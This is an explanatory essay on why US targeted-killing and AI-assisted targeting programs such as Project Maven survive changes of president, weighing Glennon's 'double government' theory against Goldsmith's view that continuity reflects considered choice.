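# How targeted-killing and AI targeting programs outlast changes of government

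## How military programs and their rules pass between governments

Targeted killing is a state's deliberate killing of a chosen person or group not in its custody, often by drone. The United States has carried out such killings since 2001 under presidents of both parties, mostly against people it links to al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and their allies. Since 2017 its military has also built software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to help find targets, starting with Project Maven, an effort to have computers sift drone video. Both programs have outlived every change of president since they began, and people disagree about why. Some think elected leaders lose control of such programs. Others think successive governments review them and decide to keep them. Judging between these views requires knowing how a strike works, what a new president inherits, and how much of it a president or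 Congress can undo.

### Where software enters a strike

Definitions of targeted killing differ somewhat in scope. Agnès Callamard (2020), in *Use of armed drones for targeted killings*, a report to the United Nations Human Rights Council, included killings by armed groups as well as states, and by sniper, car bomb or poison as well as by drone. DePetris (2022), in *Reevaluating U.S. Targeted Killing Policy*, limited the term to lethal force against a specific combatant "not already in custody", a condition that excludes the execution of prisoners. Callamard held that most targeted killings violate the right to life but that some may be legal in an armed conflict, so much of the American legal argument concerns whether the country is at war with a given group.

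A "personality strike" targets a known individual. In a "signature strike," the attackers choose targets by their behavior, such as carrying weapons or making bombs, and may never learn who they killed. According to DePetris, the George W. Bush administration first authorized signature strikes, and its successors continued them.

Algorithmic targeting is the use of software, including AI, to find, rank or propose targets, whether or not a person approves each strike. It includes more than autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. With most of the American software discussed here, a person decides whether to fire.

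For most of the 2000s, drone video went unexamined unless an analyst watched it. The Maven Smart System, a platform that the data company Palantir built out of Project Maven, changes this process at several points. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes these changes in some detail.

1. Detecting. A computer-vision model picks a truck out of the video and draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen.
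2. Identifying. An analyst checks the label and compares it with radar, intercepted signals and documents on the same map. Software can recognize a truck fairly well. Who is inside is another matter, and there the military still leans on informers and analysts, whose information Callamard considered often convoluted and speculative.
3. Proposing. Once a user selects the truck as a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, by time, distance and fuel.
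4. Approving. Someone with the authority to do so decides. Outside war zones, a president's strike rules settle who that is. The user can then send the order from the same screen.
5. Striking. The crew or unit that received the order fires.
6. Assessing. The user watches the result through the same video feeds.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to do this work in eight or nine systems, moving information between them by hand.

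Rules about lethal force mostly concern how strikes are approved, but software affects what information the person approving them sees. If engineers install a new detection model, a commander may see trucks that the old one missed, or stop seeing others, without a president having to sign anything. A program can therefore change a lot while its formal rules stay the same.

### The institutions

"The Pentagon" is shorthand for the Department of Defense, which runs the armed forces. It has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, when President Trump signed an order making that name a "secondary title", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). The House of Representatives voted in July 2026 to write the name into law, according to the Associated Press' *House votes for Department of War renaming as part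 of an annual defense bill* (2026). The margin was 216 to 212, and in late October the title still rested on the order alone, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law* (2026). The next president can drop a title that rests on an order, but dropping a name written into law would take another act of Congress.

During Trump's first term, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a short history of drone killing. According to that history, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the main US foreign spy service, regarded such killing as forbidden assassination until 2001, then began it under Bush as a secret and tentative program. The military later took over most of the strikes.

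The Office of Legal Counsel, a small office in the Justice Department, tells the president and the agencies what the law allows. Agencies treat its conclusions as binding by custom, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Campaign for Accountability v. United States Department of Justice* (2025). The questions it answers often never reach a judge, so its answers may be final.

The House and Senate armed services committees write the yearly defense policy bill, and the appropriations committees write the bills that fund the military. The two intelligence committees oversee the CIA and learn about secret operations that most other members of Congress do not hear about.

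### What a new president inherits

A president's directives stay in force after the president leaves office until someone changes them, and most have no end date, according to *Presidential Directives* (2019), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Ed Gillespie, an adviser to George W. Bush, described one Bush order as something "future presidents have to repeal or live with". How hard a policy is to repeal depends on the form it took.

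| What the president inherits | Who can change it | How fast | Does the public see the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes, such as the 2001 authorization to use force | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses | Usually months or years | Yes |
| Appropriations | Congress, on the same terms; the president proposes | At each yearly budget | Mostly; the sums for secret programs are in classified annexes |
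| Executive orders | The president; Congress too, if the order rests on a statute | The same day | Yes, in the Federal Register |
| Classified presidential policies | The president | The same day | Often not for years |
| Pentagon directives | The secretary, or the president through the secretary | A day to withdraw, months to rewrite | Usually, if unclassified |
| Legal opinions | The Office of Legal Counsel, the attorney general or the president | No fixed time | Only if the government releases the new opinion |
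| Contracts | The agency that signed; Congress, through money | Days to give notice, often far longer to replace the work | In part |
| Career staff | Agency heads, within personnel law | Years | Rarely |

A new president can easily reverse a predecessor's executive order. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell workers that they did not have to join a union. Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush in 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) uses this sequence to show how easily orders are undone when the parties disagree. The guide also gives an example in which a new president's order was not enough to end an existing policy. In his first week Obama ordered the prison at Guantánamo Bay closed within a year, but it was still open in July 2024. Congress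 had refused to fund moving the prisoners to the United States, and a president cannot use an order to spend money that Congress has not granted.

Congress has a harder time overruling a president's directive. If the directive is based on power that Congress delegated, Congress can repeal it, rewrite the underlying law or deny the funds, but each of these takes a bill that the president can veto. Congress may not be able to repeal a directive based on the president's own constitutional powers, as many military directives are.

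Presidential policies on national security go by different names under different presidents, and the public often cannot read them. The Federation of American Scientists' *National Security and LGBTQI+ Rights*, a post on some of Biden's early directives, notes that these documents do not appear in the Federal Register, that presidents do not consistently give them to Congress, and that about half are classified.

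In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. One sentence of it rescinded Biden's memorandum on the same subject, which had remained in effect for more than 16 months under Trump even though he thought his predecessors had burdened military AI with too much bureaucracy. Trump also gave the secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, and called for a classified annex in the same period. Agencies were to end contracts with companies that had repeatedly acted against the new policy, but could grant waivers of up to a year where national security required it. The waivers suggest that the White House expected some suppliers to be hard to drop.

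Legal opinions also tend to persist between administrations. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel should "not lightly depart" from its past opinions, according to *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), but it can reconsider and withdraw them. Many opinions are never published, and the delay for the others varies widely. By the dates on the department's *Office of Legal Counsel* page, the office published an opinion on a military operation in Venezuela three weeks after signing it, and one on the Treasury's cash balance after almost three years.

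Unlike everything else in the table, money runs out if nobody acts. Congress grants most defense money for one year or a few, so programs need repeated approval. A program is more secure if it is a "program of record", a formally approved acquisition program with its own continuing place in the Pentagon budget. It is included in the next budget request unless somebody removes it, while a pilot project depends on whatever money its managers can find each year. However, program-of-record status also gives Congress a specific line to find and cut. In March 2026, the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered that the Maven Smart System be made a program of record.

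The influence of career staff is the hardest part of this inheritance to assess. A new president appoints a few thousand people, but most of the officers, analysts and lawyers who run the programs stay. According to the Lowy Institute article, military and intelligence organizations change their practices slowly, and Trump could expand drone strikes only because two earlier administrations had built the means. That seems plausible, but it is one interpretation of a single case. It also shows only that staff can make a program easy to expand, not that they can prevent a president from ending it.

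### Secrecy and requests for records

Officials classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security. The current system is based on an order that Obama signed in December 2009. An official who classifies a document sets a date for its release, up to 25 years away. If the official sets no date, the limit is 10 years. Some information can stay classified longer, for instance to protect a human source. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010) still cited the order as authority in July 2026, after three changes of president.

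The agency that classified a document can release it early, and so can the president. The intelligence committees also have a way to release documents, which the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes. If the Senate committee votes to disclose a document, the president has five days to object in writing. If the president objects, the question goes to the full Senate in closed session.

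The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gives the public a right to government records, with nine exemptions, and people can sue if their requests are refused. The exemptions cover properly classified material and many documents that record internal advice. In October 2025 the D.C. Circuit held that the act did not require the release of any of the Office of Legal Counsel opinions that a watchdog group had sought. A person can also ask an agency to review a particular document for declassification, but the request must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which is very hard for someone who does not know that the document exists.

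### Democratic review and lock-in

Democratic review, as the term will serve here, comes down to three abilities of voters, legislators and courts:

- to learn that a program exists, and enough about it to judge it;
- to alter it, for example by narrowing who may be attacked or requiring a person's approval;
- to end it.

Having one of these abilities does not guarantee the others. A senator on the intelligence committee may know a great deal about a program but be unable to tell voters about it. An elected president has real control over a secret program and can end it in an afternoon, but voters cannot reward or punish a decision they never hear about. A law that bans a practice outright goes far toward providing the last ability, but it does little good if nobody can find out whether the practice has stopped.

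Continuity means that a program is still running after the government has changed, even if every one of those governments wanted it. Lock-in means that ending or changing the program would be so expensive or disruptive that leaders who would not start it today still keep it. If a president continues drone strikes out of a belief that they work, that is continuity without lock-in. A defense secretary who wants to replace a piece of software, but cannot do it without crippling a headquarters in the middle of a war, is locked in at least for a while. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described a mild version of lock-in in 2026, after the department fell out with Anthropic, whose AI models worked inside the Maven Smart System. In remarks quoted by CSIS, Michael said the department could not easily just turn on other models.

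A program's survival alone does not show which of these explains it. Guantánamo is decent evidence of something like lock-in because a president tried to close it and failed. Biden's AI memorandum lasted 16 months until a single sentence ended it, so it probably survived through neglect. The most informative cases are those in which a leader had the power to end a program and had said they wanted to.

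The distinction is harder to apply to political pressure. A president who stops the strikes will be blamed for the next attack, and may continue them for that reason alone. If that counts as lock-in, so does almost any popular policy, and the term stops being useful. It seems better to reserve it for obstacles that would remain even if voters wanted the program gone, such as the lack of a substitute, a legal commitment or the loss of people who know how to do the work any other way.

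## The case that programs escape elected control

Barack Obama criticized the Bush administration's counterterrorism methods when he ran for president in 2008, and he ended torture once in office. Otherwise, according to John Rizzo, the CIA's top lawyer during the handover, the new administration "changed virtually nothing" in the agency's programs. In *National Security and Double Government*, Michael Glennon (2014) quoted Rizzo and listed many policies that Obama had kept, including detention without trial and targeted killing, which expanded during his presidency.

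Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University and a former counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked why policy stays the same when voters replace a president with one of that president's critics. In an interview for Tufts Now, *Shadow Government* (2014), he said the extent of the continuity surprised even him, and he compared changing national policy to changing the course of an aircraft carrier. His answer, which he later expanded into a book, is probably the fullest statement of the view that elections change who speaks for a program more than they change the program itself.

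### Double government

The theory comes from Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist who thought Britain had two sets of institutions. The monarchy and the House of Lords impressed the public, while the cabinet and the House of Commons governed. In Glennon's American version, the president, Congress and the courts are the institutions that impress the public. He calls them "Madisonian", after James Madison, the main designer of the constitutional system. He argues that national security policy is actually run by several hundred senior officials in the military, the intelligence agencies, the State Department and law enforcement. He calls these officials "Trumanites", because President Truman set up the CIA and much of the rest of the system they run.

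Glennon thinks the managers respond to incentives and did not conspire to take power. They also have an advantage in numbers. In 2004, 247 of the 668,000 civilian employees at the Defense Department and related agencies were political appointees.

The most important incentive is to avoid blame. Managers can expect questions from investigators if the government does too little and an attack succeeds, whereas the cost of doing too much falls on taxpayers and the politicians who have to raise the money. Glennon therefore expects security programs to be "sticky down", or easier to grow than to shrink.

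He also observes that an official takes little risk by continuing someone else's policy, since its failure will embarrass someone else, and that proposing a limit is more dangerous. This fits targeted killing rather well. If a rule bars strikes on a certain kind of target and a person of that kind later carries out an attack, people will want to know who wrote the rule.

### Why presidents go along

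Glennon concedes that a president could reverse all of this with an order, but he argues that no president would because the consequences would be too painful. When Obama reviewed the war in Afghanistan, he asked eighteen advisers whether any thought the United States should leave, and nobody spoke. The military offered him four options for troop levels, and he complained that two were unrealistic and the others were practically the same. An aide warned him that if he went below the military's number, three top commanders and the defense secretary might resign.

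Drone strikes had similar backing. Vali Nasr, who had worked on the region at the State Department, recalled that the CIA, the director of national intelligence, the Pentagon and Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, all supported the strikes and together discouraged debate about their wider effects. Glennon adds that for significant periods people who had served under Bush held all of these positions. This is weaker evidence of lost presidential control than it seems, because Obama chose Brennan and asked Robert Gates to stay on as defense secretary. A president who wanted to end the strikes could have hired people who agreed.

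The CIA's history is better evidence that an agency can develop a stake in work it once considered forbidden. After the September 11 attacks, working on terrorism became the way to advance a career there. According to the journalist Mark Mazzetti, whose history of the agency Glennon cites, analysts wanted to work on the subject because their findings might reach the president's morning briefing. The work of spies and generals became more alike, and the agency's influence grew. When it asked Obama for authority to expand its drone program and start new paramilitary operations, he told his advisers, "The CIA gets what it wants." He could have been giving in to the agency, but he could equally have been stating his own preference.

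Some of the pressure started before Obama took office. In *National Security State*, a review of Glennon's book in Reason, Gene Healy of the libertarian Cato Institute retells the journalist James Mann's story about Michael Hayden, then the CIA director, and other senior intelligence officials. They set out to scare the incoming team into keeping existing programs, and privately called the effort the "Aw, Shit! Campaign". Two of Obama's senior lawyers later compared the military's demand for more targeted killings to a train. One of them, Jeh Johnson of the Pentagon, thought anyone who wanted to halt it would have to jump in front of it.

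### Courts and Congress

Judges rarely rule on whether a security program is lawful. In Glennon's account, they usually dismiss the case first because the plaintiff cannot show a personal injury, the dispute is for politicians to resolve, or a trial would expose state secrets. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away people who believed the government was intercepting their communications, ruling that their fear was too speculative. They could not prove the interception because it was secret. Courts have also been reluctant to interfere with wars. In 1973, Justice William O. Douglas ordered a halt to the bombing of Cambodia, and the full Court overturned the order nine hours later.

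Members of Congress have to vote on everything from medical taxes to Syria, so they rely on the agencies for information about security. They also fear what Glennon calls the "if only" argument, that an attack would never have happened if only some power had still been in place. Few voters notice a vote to leave a program alone, but they would certainly hear who had voted to end one if an attack followed.

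One program resumed within months of being cancelled. In March 2004 the Justice Department decided that part of the National Security Agency's (NSA's) surveillance, reportedly its collection of internet records, was illegal, and Bush withdrew his approval. Government lawyers immediately began looking for another legal basis, and in July a judge on the secret surveillance court supplied one. Glennon treats this as a sign that outside checks are weak, which seems right. But it does not show officials defying a president, because Bush had never wanted to lose the program.

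### Could anything count against the theory?

Presidents sometimes overrule the managers. Obama approved the raid that killed Osama bin Laden against the advice of Gates and others, and he joined the war in Libya over Gates's objections. Glennon argues that double government needs a few such cases, because the public must keep believing that a different president would mean a different policy. This makes his theory very hard to falsify, since it can explain the managers' losses as well as their wins.

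In *Reason*, Healy examined four major decisions about war under Obama. The managers fought for the troop surge in Afghanistan and for more drone strikes, and got both. They generally opposed the Libyan war, and some prominent ones seemed reluctant to fight the Islamic State. He concluded that they got their way about half the time, which is less than one would expect of people who run policy. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government*, a short notice from the University of Virginia's law school, calls Glennon's theory "only partly correct" because the White House led on Iran, Israel and Cuba in reality as well as in appearance.

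The political scientist Clifford Bob, in *Shadow Government and the Eclipse of Democracy*, had trouble telling who belonged to which camp. Officials at the top of the Bush administration pushed CIA analysts for intelligence that would support invading Iraq, so in that case the politicians were pressuring the agency. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a stronger president would help if unelected officials are the problem but would make things worse if presidents already have too much power.

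Glennon replies, in a passage from the book that Healy quotes in Reason, that a theory of institutions can predict "only tendency over time", and that his predicts only that security policy will change little from one administration to the next. That is a fair defense, but it means that continuity alone does little to support his theory over its rivals, which predict the same tendency. Policy will also change little if every new president reads the intelligence and concludes that the last one was right. Glennon accepts that the explanations overlap. Testing them against each other requires cases in which a president clearly wanted one thing and the managers another, and it is not obvious that drone strikes under Obama were such a case.

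The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records was central to Glennon's main case study. In July 2013 the House voted 217 to 205 against stopping it, but Congress ended it two years later, which counts against the stronger version of the argument. The agency kept a narrower way of getting records from the phone companies, however, so the episode may support both sides.

### How one president's rules become the next one's starting point

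The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which sued to obtain the strike rules of both Obama and Trump, has argued that each president who kills under secret rules makes the practice more normal for the next. The first president to do it has to claim a new power, while the second only has to keep an existing policy. If the two come from different parties, the parties largely stop arguing about it. A third president can then loosen the rules, and the public will debate that change rather than whether the government should be killing people far from any battlefield. On this view, even careful rules do some harm, because a procedure for approving killings makes them look like ordinary administration.

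Glennon points out that courts tend to read silence from Congress as consent, so a practice that nobody stops gains legal authority over time. The officials who carry it out also gain some protection from prosecution if government lawyers have approved it in writing.

Obama seemed to share the worry while he was president. In a May 2013 speech, he warned that the country might "continue to grant Presidents unbound powers", and Healy, discussing the speech in Reason, thought he sounded like his own opposition.

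If repetition makes secret killing normal, it should also normalize whatever limits the rules contain. Anyone who uses the normalization argument to claim that only the permissions last needs to explain why the limits don't.

### Path dependence

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Paul Pierson (2000) gave a more general reason why policies persist. He defined path dependence as a process driven by increasing returns, in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more attractive relative to the alternatives.

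A standard illustration uses an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same color. If the first draw is red, the chance of drawing red again rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the second draw is also red, the chance rises to 3/4. After many draws, the proportion of red balls settles at a level that depends mostly on luck in the first few draws.

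Military programs can become harder to end the longer they run, even if no manager wants to thwart the president. The government pays for airfields and data links at the start, and later users get them almost free. Crews and analysts improve with practice, while people who know how to do the job another way retire. Allies and other agencies adapt their own systems to the program. Ambitious officers join programs they expect to last, which helps those programs survive.

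Pierson thought politics especially prone to positive feedback. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) lists his four reasons: the central role of collective action, the density of institutions, the ability of people in authority to use it to get more, and the complexity and opacity of politics. The last two seem most relevant to secret programs. Officials who run such a program can often decide what its critics get to see, and it is very hard to tell whether a strike prevented an attack or provoked one. A bad strike policy might therefore go uncorrected for years, whereas a company with a bad product loses customers fairly soon.

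If practice has made the program better than the alternatives, keeping it is sensible. Increasing returns are a problem for democratic control when the program survives because the alternatives have deteriorated or because it has become too hard to abandon.

### What a successor has to weigh

All of these arguments can be put as a single comparison. A new president ends a program only if:

*gain from ending it > lost capability + switching cost + expected blame*

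The gain from ending a program includes money saved, bystanders' lives spared, better relations with other countries and a kept promise. Lost capability is whatever the program achieved beyond the next best method. Switching cost includes retraining for that method and any gap in coverage during the move. Expected blame is the chance of a later attack multiplied by the political damage it would do. James Jones, Obama's first national security adviser, described the fear of such blame in a remark quoted in Reason, saying that nobody wants to be the one who gives up a power and then sees "something happen" three weeks later.

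If a president ends a program and an attack follows, opponents can blame the president by saying the program might have prevented it, whether or not it would have.

The numbers below are invented, use arbitrary units, and cover one four-year term. A president who ends the program faces expected blame of 20, which is a 10 percent chance of an attack times damage of 200. A president who never started the program faces much less blame, here 2, because few people would complain about the absence of a program they had never heard of.

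| | Deciding whether to start | Deciding whether to end it after one term | Deciding whether to end it after three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from doing without it | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Capability forgone | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Switching cost | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Expected blame | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Total cost of doing without it | 42 | 75 | 100 |
| Decision | Do not start | Keep | Keep |
| Decision if blame did not count | Do not start | End | Keep |

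In this example, the program does 60 units of harm and 40 of benefit, so nobody would start it. After one term, the reasons to keep it add up to 55 units, which is still less than the harm, so a president who ignored blame would end it. Fear of being blamed for ending it adds another 20 units, which brings the total to 75, and the program stays. It is not yet locked in, because only that political fear keeps it running.

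By the end of the third term, other methods have decayed, so giving up the program means losing 50 instead of 40, even though it protects people no better than before. Switching also costs twice as much. Because of this lock-in, even a president who cared nothing about blame would keep the program.

The country would do better to end the program early, because it would lose 15 once and avoid losing 20 in every term afterward. But the president who ends it takes the loss of 15 and risks the blame, while most of the benefit goes to later presidents, possibly from the other party.

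The example relies heavily on officials being blamed more for ending a program than for never starting one, and the difference is not always large. After September 11, many people blamed officials for things the government had not done. Voters can also punish a president for a strike that kills the wrong people. If they did so reliably, the gain from ending the program would be well above 60 and the problem would mostly disappear.

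### What AI might add

People who hold this view expect AI to make programs even harder to end, first because it reduces the number of people a program needs. Glennon noted that about five million government positions required security clearances, and he thought a distrusted government would struggle to fill them with people who would keep its secrets. Any analyst might object, resign or go to a newspaper, as Edward Snowden did in 2013 to expose the NSA's surveillance. If software sorts the video and ranks the targets, the program employs fewer people who might do so.

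Updates to AI targeting software, such as a new version of a detection model, attract far less public notice than sending soldiers abroad, which their families notice. Voters who do not know what the software does will give a president no credit for switching it off, so a president has less to gain politically from ending its use.

An airbase takes years to build, but a working software platform can reach another headquarters as soon as someone sets up the accounts. Staff there may soon forget how they worked without it, which would add to any dependence on the supplier. The switching cost, which takes three terms to reach 30 in the table, might therefore reach that level in one.

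The managers in Glennon's theory are powerful because presidents cannot do without them and the organizations they run. If software does much of their work, a president might find it easier to change a program, or to expand one over the objections of career officers who would once have slowed it down. Elected control would then be stronger than Glennon's theory suggests, even if voters knew less about how the president was using it.

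## The case that governments choose continuity and can reverse it

In May 2009 former vice president Dick Cheney accused the Obama administration of dismantling the policies that had prevented another September 11. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had run the Office of Legal Counsel under Bush in 2003 and 2004, thought nearly the opposite was true. In *The Cheney Fallacy*, an essay for The New Republic, he reviewed eleven parts of Bush's counterterrorism program and concluded that Obama had copied most of it, expanded some and narrowed only a little.

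Glennon looked at much the same record and concluded that elected leaders had lost control. Goldsmith thinks Obama kept the program because Congress, the courts and the press had by then made it acceptable to him. Other critics think people exaggerate the continuity, because presidents do end policies, sometimes important ones. These two replies to Glennon often appear together, but they are in tension, because the more Obama ended, the less continuity Goldsmith has to explain.

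### Continuity as considered agreement

Goldsmith's main point in 2009 was that the program Obama inherited differed from the one Bush started. In the first two years after the attacks, Bush acted mostly alone. Congress then approved modified versions of his approach to surveillance, detention and military trials. The Supreme Court ruled that part of the Geneva Conventions applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda, and Congress and the courts both restricted interrogation. In a later article, Goldsmith described the policies of January 2009 as the product of a four-year pushback against Cheney's policies.

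He gave three further reasons. Presidents of both parties had long claimed many of these powers. Bush had also made some decisions that were very hard to undo, such as bringing prisoners to Guantánamo. And a president reads the threat reports every day and knows that the public will blame the president alone for an attack, which is easier to forget as a candidate. Glennon could accept the last two reasons without changing his theory, so the disagreement is about the pushback.

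Goldsmith made the pushback his central explanation in *Power and Constraint* (2012), a book based partly on dozens of interviews with officials, judges, journalists and activists. It describes how reporters exposed the CIA's secret prisons and the warrantless wiretapping program although the Bush administration asked them not to. An investigator inside the CIA found abuses in the interrogation program and helped change it before the public knew of them. Human rights lawyers won cases for Guantánamo prisoners at the Supreme Court, and Republican senators worked with serving generals to limit what interrogators could do. In *Obama*, an essay summarizing the book, Goldsmith wrote that the other branches had "vetted, altered, and blessed" almost all of the program by the time Obama took over.

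Goldsmith also predicted in the spring of 2008 that the next president would not undo Bush's policies, even if that president was Obama, according to Harvard Law School's article about the book, *A harmonious system of mutual frustration*. His prediction deserves some credit, though Glennon's theory would have led to the same one.

Targeted killing fits the argument less well than detention or surveillance does. In *The Cheney Fallacy*, Goldsmith himself observed that targeted killing had gone on for over a decade without pushback from Congress. Nobody had altered it much, so approval consisted mostly of a lack of objection. Congress had authorized the war against al-Qaeda and could have objected to how presidents fought it, but its silence is a much weaker form of agreement than a statute passed after two years of argument.

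"Choice" may also not be the right word for what Obama did. Goldsmith (2010), replying to a critic in *David Cole on Obama v. Bush*, attributed Obama's similarity to Bush to "structural forces much larger than the predilections of two very different presidents". This resembles Glennon's argument, but Glennon attributes the pressure to a few hundred unelected officials, whereas Goldsmith also includes legislators, judges and public opinion. A president constrained by Congress is still under democratic control, arguably more so than one who can do anything.

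Goldsmith has since become much more pessimistic. In *We have to deal with presidential power* (2025), The Salt Lake Tribune's reprint of his New York Times essay, he wrote that Trump's second administration had eliminated the legal and customary checks inside the executive branch. Like the ACLU, he worried that each president's novel step becomes the precedent for a bigger one. After the 2026 attack on Iran, he wrote in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* that there are "no effective legal limitations within the executive branch" on a president's use of force and that the courts have never supplied any, so politics is the only remaining limit. In *Concentration of Power in the Executive* (2025), Koh similarly blamed the growth of presidential power for a democracy "increasingly prone to waging forever wars".

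Goldsmith's 2012 argument relied heavily on government lawyers and inspectors, so by his own account much of it no longer describes Washington. His claim about responsibility still applies. He holds Congress as answerable for the Iran attack as the president, because it paid for an enormous military and chose not to restrict its use. On that view, continuity is still a choice, though a more passive one than he described in 2012.

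### Rivals abroad

Courts have had little to do with AI targeting, and people who think any government would build it usually point to China and Ukraine instead. Kraus (2026) reports several versions of this argument in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven. General Chris Donahue, whose troops had used Maven's software to help Ukraine, put it most bluntly. He told Manson the military had no real choice, because "your adversaries are going to choose for you".

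The argument is that if China can find and strike targets faster than the United States can, the United States may lose a war over Taiwan. Every administration faces that risk and will therefore build the software, whatever its candidate said about drones or forever wars. According to an analysis that Colonel Drew Cukor, Maven's first chief, commissioned for the Marine Corps, major wars are rare, but a country unprepared for one "faces catastrophe". By this reasoning, the low odds of such a war this year don't justify waiting.

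Ukraine gave supporters more concrete evidence. From the spring of 2022, Donahue's corps passed the Ukrainians the locations of possible Russian targets, as many as 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. People who had doubted the software also changed their minds. In 2022 a pointed skeptic of Maven took over the agency that had absorbed much of the project, and within a few years he was fully persuaded. His change of mind looks roughly like considered agreement, since he could have withheld resources from the project and came to support it after watching it work. But an agency's director also has other reasons to like a growing program inside the agency.

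Competition with China seems to explain well why the United States would build some kind of AI targeting, but it explains less about the particular program. It does not settle who must approve a strike, which company should own the software, or how much of it Congress gets to see. It also has almost no bearing on whether to use the software against militants in Somalia, who have no comparable system. The figure of 267 targets in a day measures speed. Judging whether the software was any good would also require knowing how many of the 267 were what the analysts thought they were.

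American voters are also badly placed to test the premise, because they have even less information than officials do. When Manson asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI in war, the official replied that it is very difficult to know what is in your enemy's mind.

### Would better intelligence spare civilians?

Some supporters would want AI targeting even without a rival, because they expect it to kill fewer bystanders. On August 29, 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike that did not use Maven's software killed ten civilians. One member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have survived if the effort to put AI on drone video had not been delayed, and blamed Google, which had let its Maven contract lapse after its employees protested in 2018.

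Software does not get tired, and it could catch things that people miss. Kraus recounts an early raid on which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. But the Kabul strike does not seem to have happened because analysts missed something in the footage. According to Just Security's *The Biden Drone Playbook*, the military's investigations of that strike and of an earlier one in Syria revealed chronic confirmation bias and too few resources for checking whether the targets were civilians. A model that detects a man loading a car will not help much if the analyst has already decided that the man is a terrorist.

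If software halved the civilian deaths in an average strike, but commanders who now had more targets ordered three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. These figures are invented, but Kraus raises the same concern and considers the net effect of automation on civilian deaths unclear. A Google engineer who had opposed the Maven contract complained that people always say AI will save lives without specifying how.

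### The end of the CIA's interrogation program

David Cole, a law professor and frequent critic of the Bush administration, thought claims of continuity were greatly exaggerated. In *The War on Terror*, a 2010 essay in The New Republic, he argued that Obama's policy was not "Bush Lite", because Obama accepted legal limits that Bush had disregarded. Benjamin Wittes of the website Lawfare compared the two presidents from four perspectives in *David Cole on Continuity and Change*, and concluded that the degree of continuity depended greatly on the perspective. Checking what stopped in a single program makes the comparison more concrete.

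After September 11, the CIA held terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad and tortured some of them during questioning, including by waterboarding. Two days after taking office, Obama signed *Executive Order 13491* (2009), which required the CIA to close its prisons as fast as possible and never open another. He limited all government interrogators dealing with prisoners from an armed conflict to the techniques in the Army's published manual, except that the FBI could keep using its ordinary, noncoercive methods. He also barred interrogators from relying on anything the Justice Department had written about interrogation law between September 11, 2001 and his inauguration, unless the attorney general gave further guidance. The order suggests that Obama, rather than the officials under him, was running the policy.

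Goldsmith replied that the prisons Obama closed were already empty. According to a timeline by the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ, the CIA reportedly last used its harsh interrogation techniques in November 2007 and stopped holding suspects in April 2008, nine months before Obama's inauguration. The Bush administration had begun to retreat well before that. It retracted a memo authorizing waterboarding after The Washington Post published it, according to an article in The New York Review of Books. Goldsmith still counted ending the prisons and the interrogation program as the biggest difference between Bush and Obama.

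A president can restart an idle program, so the empty cells matter less than he suggests. Donald Trump said during his campaign that he would bring back torture, and his staff soon had a draft order ready. The draft, *Detention and Interrogation of Enemy Combatants*, would have revoked Obama's order and asked intelligence officials whether to resume CIA interrogations, possibly in CIA prisons. The White House disowned the draft when it leaked in January 2017, but three administration officials confirmed that the White House had circulated it to National Security Council staff, according to Anchorage Daily News' *White House draft order calls for review* (2017).

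In its defense policy act for 2016, Congress wrote Obama's limit on interrogation techniques into law. The drafters of the Trump administration's plan to reopen CIA "black sites" called this "a significant statutory barrier". Miller (2017), in *Donald Trump discards plans to reopen CIA 'black sites'*, reported that less than two weeks after the draft leaked, the White House had a new version without the plan. Senator John McCain had objected, as had Trump's defense secretary, Jim Mattis, and CIA director, Mike Pompeo. Trump still said he thought torture worked, but he deferred to them.

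This was a very strong test of the reversal, and the reversal held. It also complicates Glennon's picture of officials who cling to programs, because the head of the agency did not want this one back. One likely reason is that officials now risked blame for running the program rather than for ending it. Obama's attorney general had reopened criminal investigations of CIA officers, and the drafters of the 2017 order said this had hurt morale, even though prosecutors charged none of the interrogators. An official who mainly wants to avoid trouble will defend the current policy, even if that policy is a ban.

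Some of the work continued in other forms. Obama's order exempted places used to hold people only briefly, and it assigned a task force to study the transfer of prisoners to other countries. His administration kept the old legal standard for such transfers, which prohibited one only if torture was more likely than not. Goldsmith (2009) pointed out in *The detainee shell game* that the United States was meanwhile holding more people at Bagram Air Base in Afghanistan, where they had fewer rights than at Guantánamo. It was also getting foreign intelligence services to capture and question others, and it was killing more suspects with drones, which removed the need to detain them.

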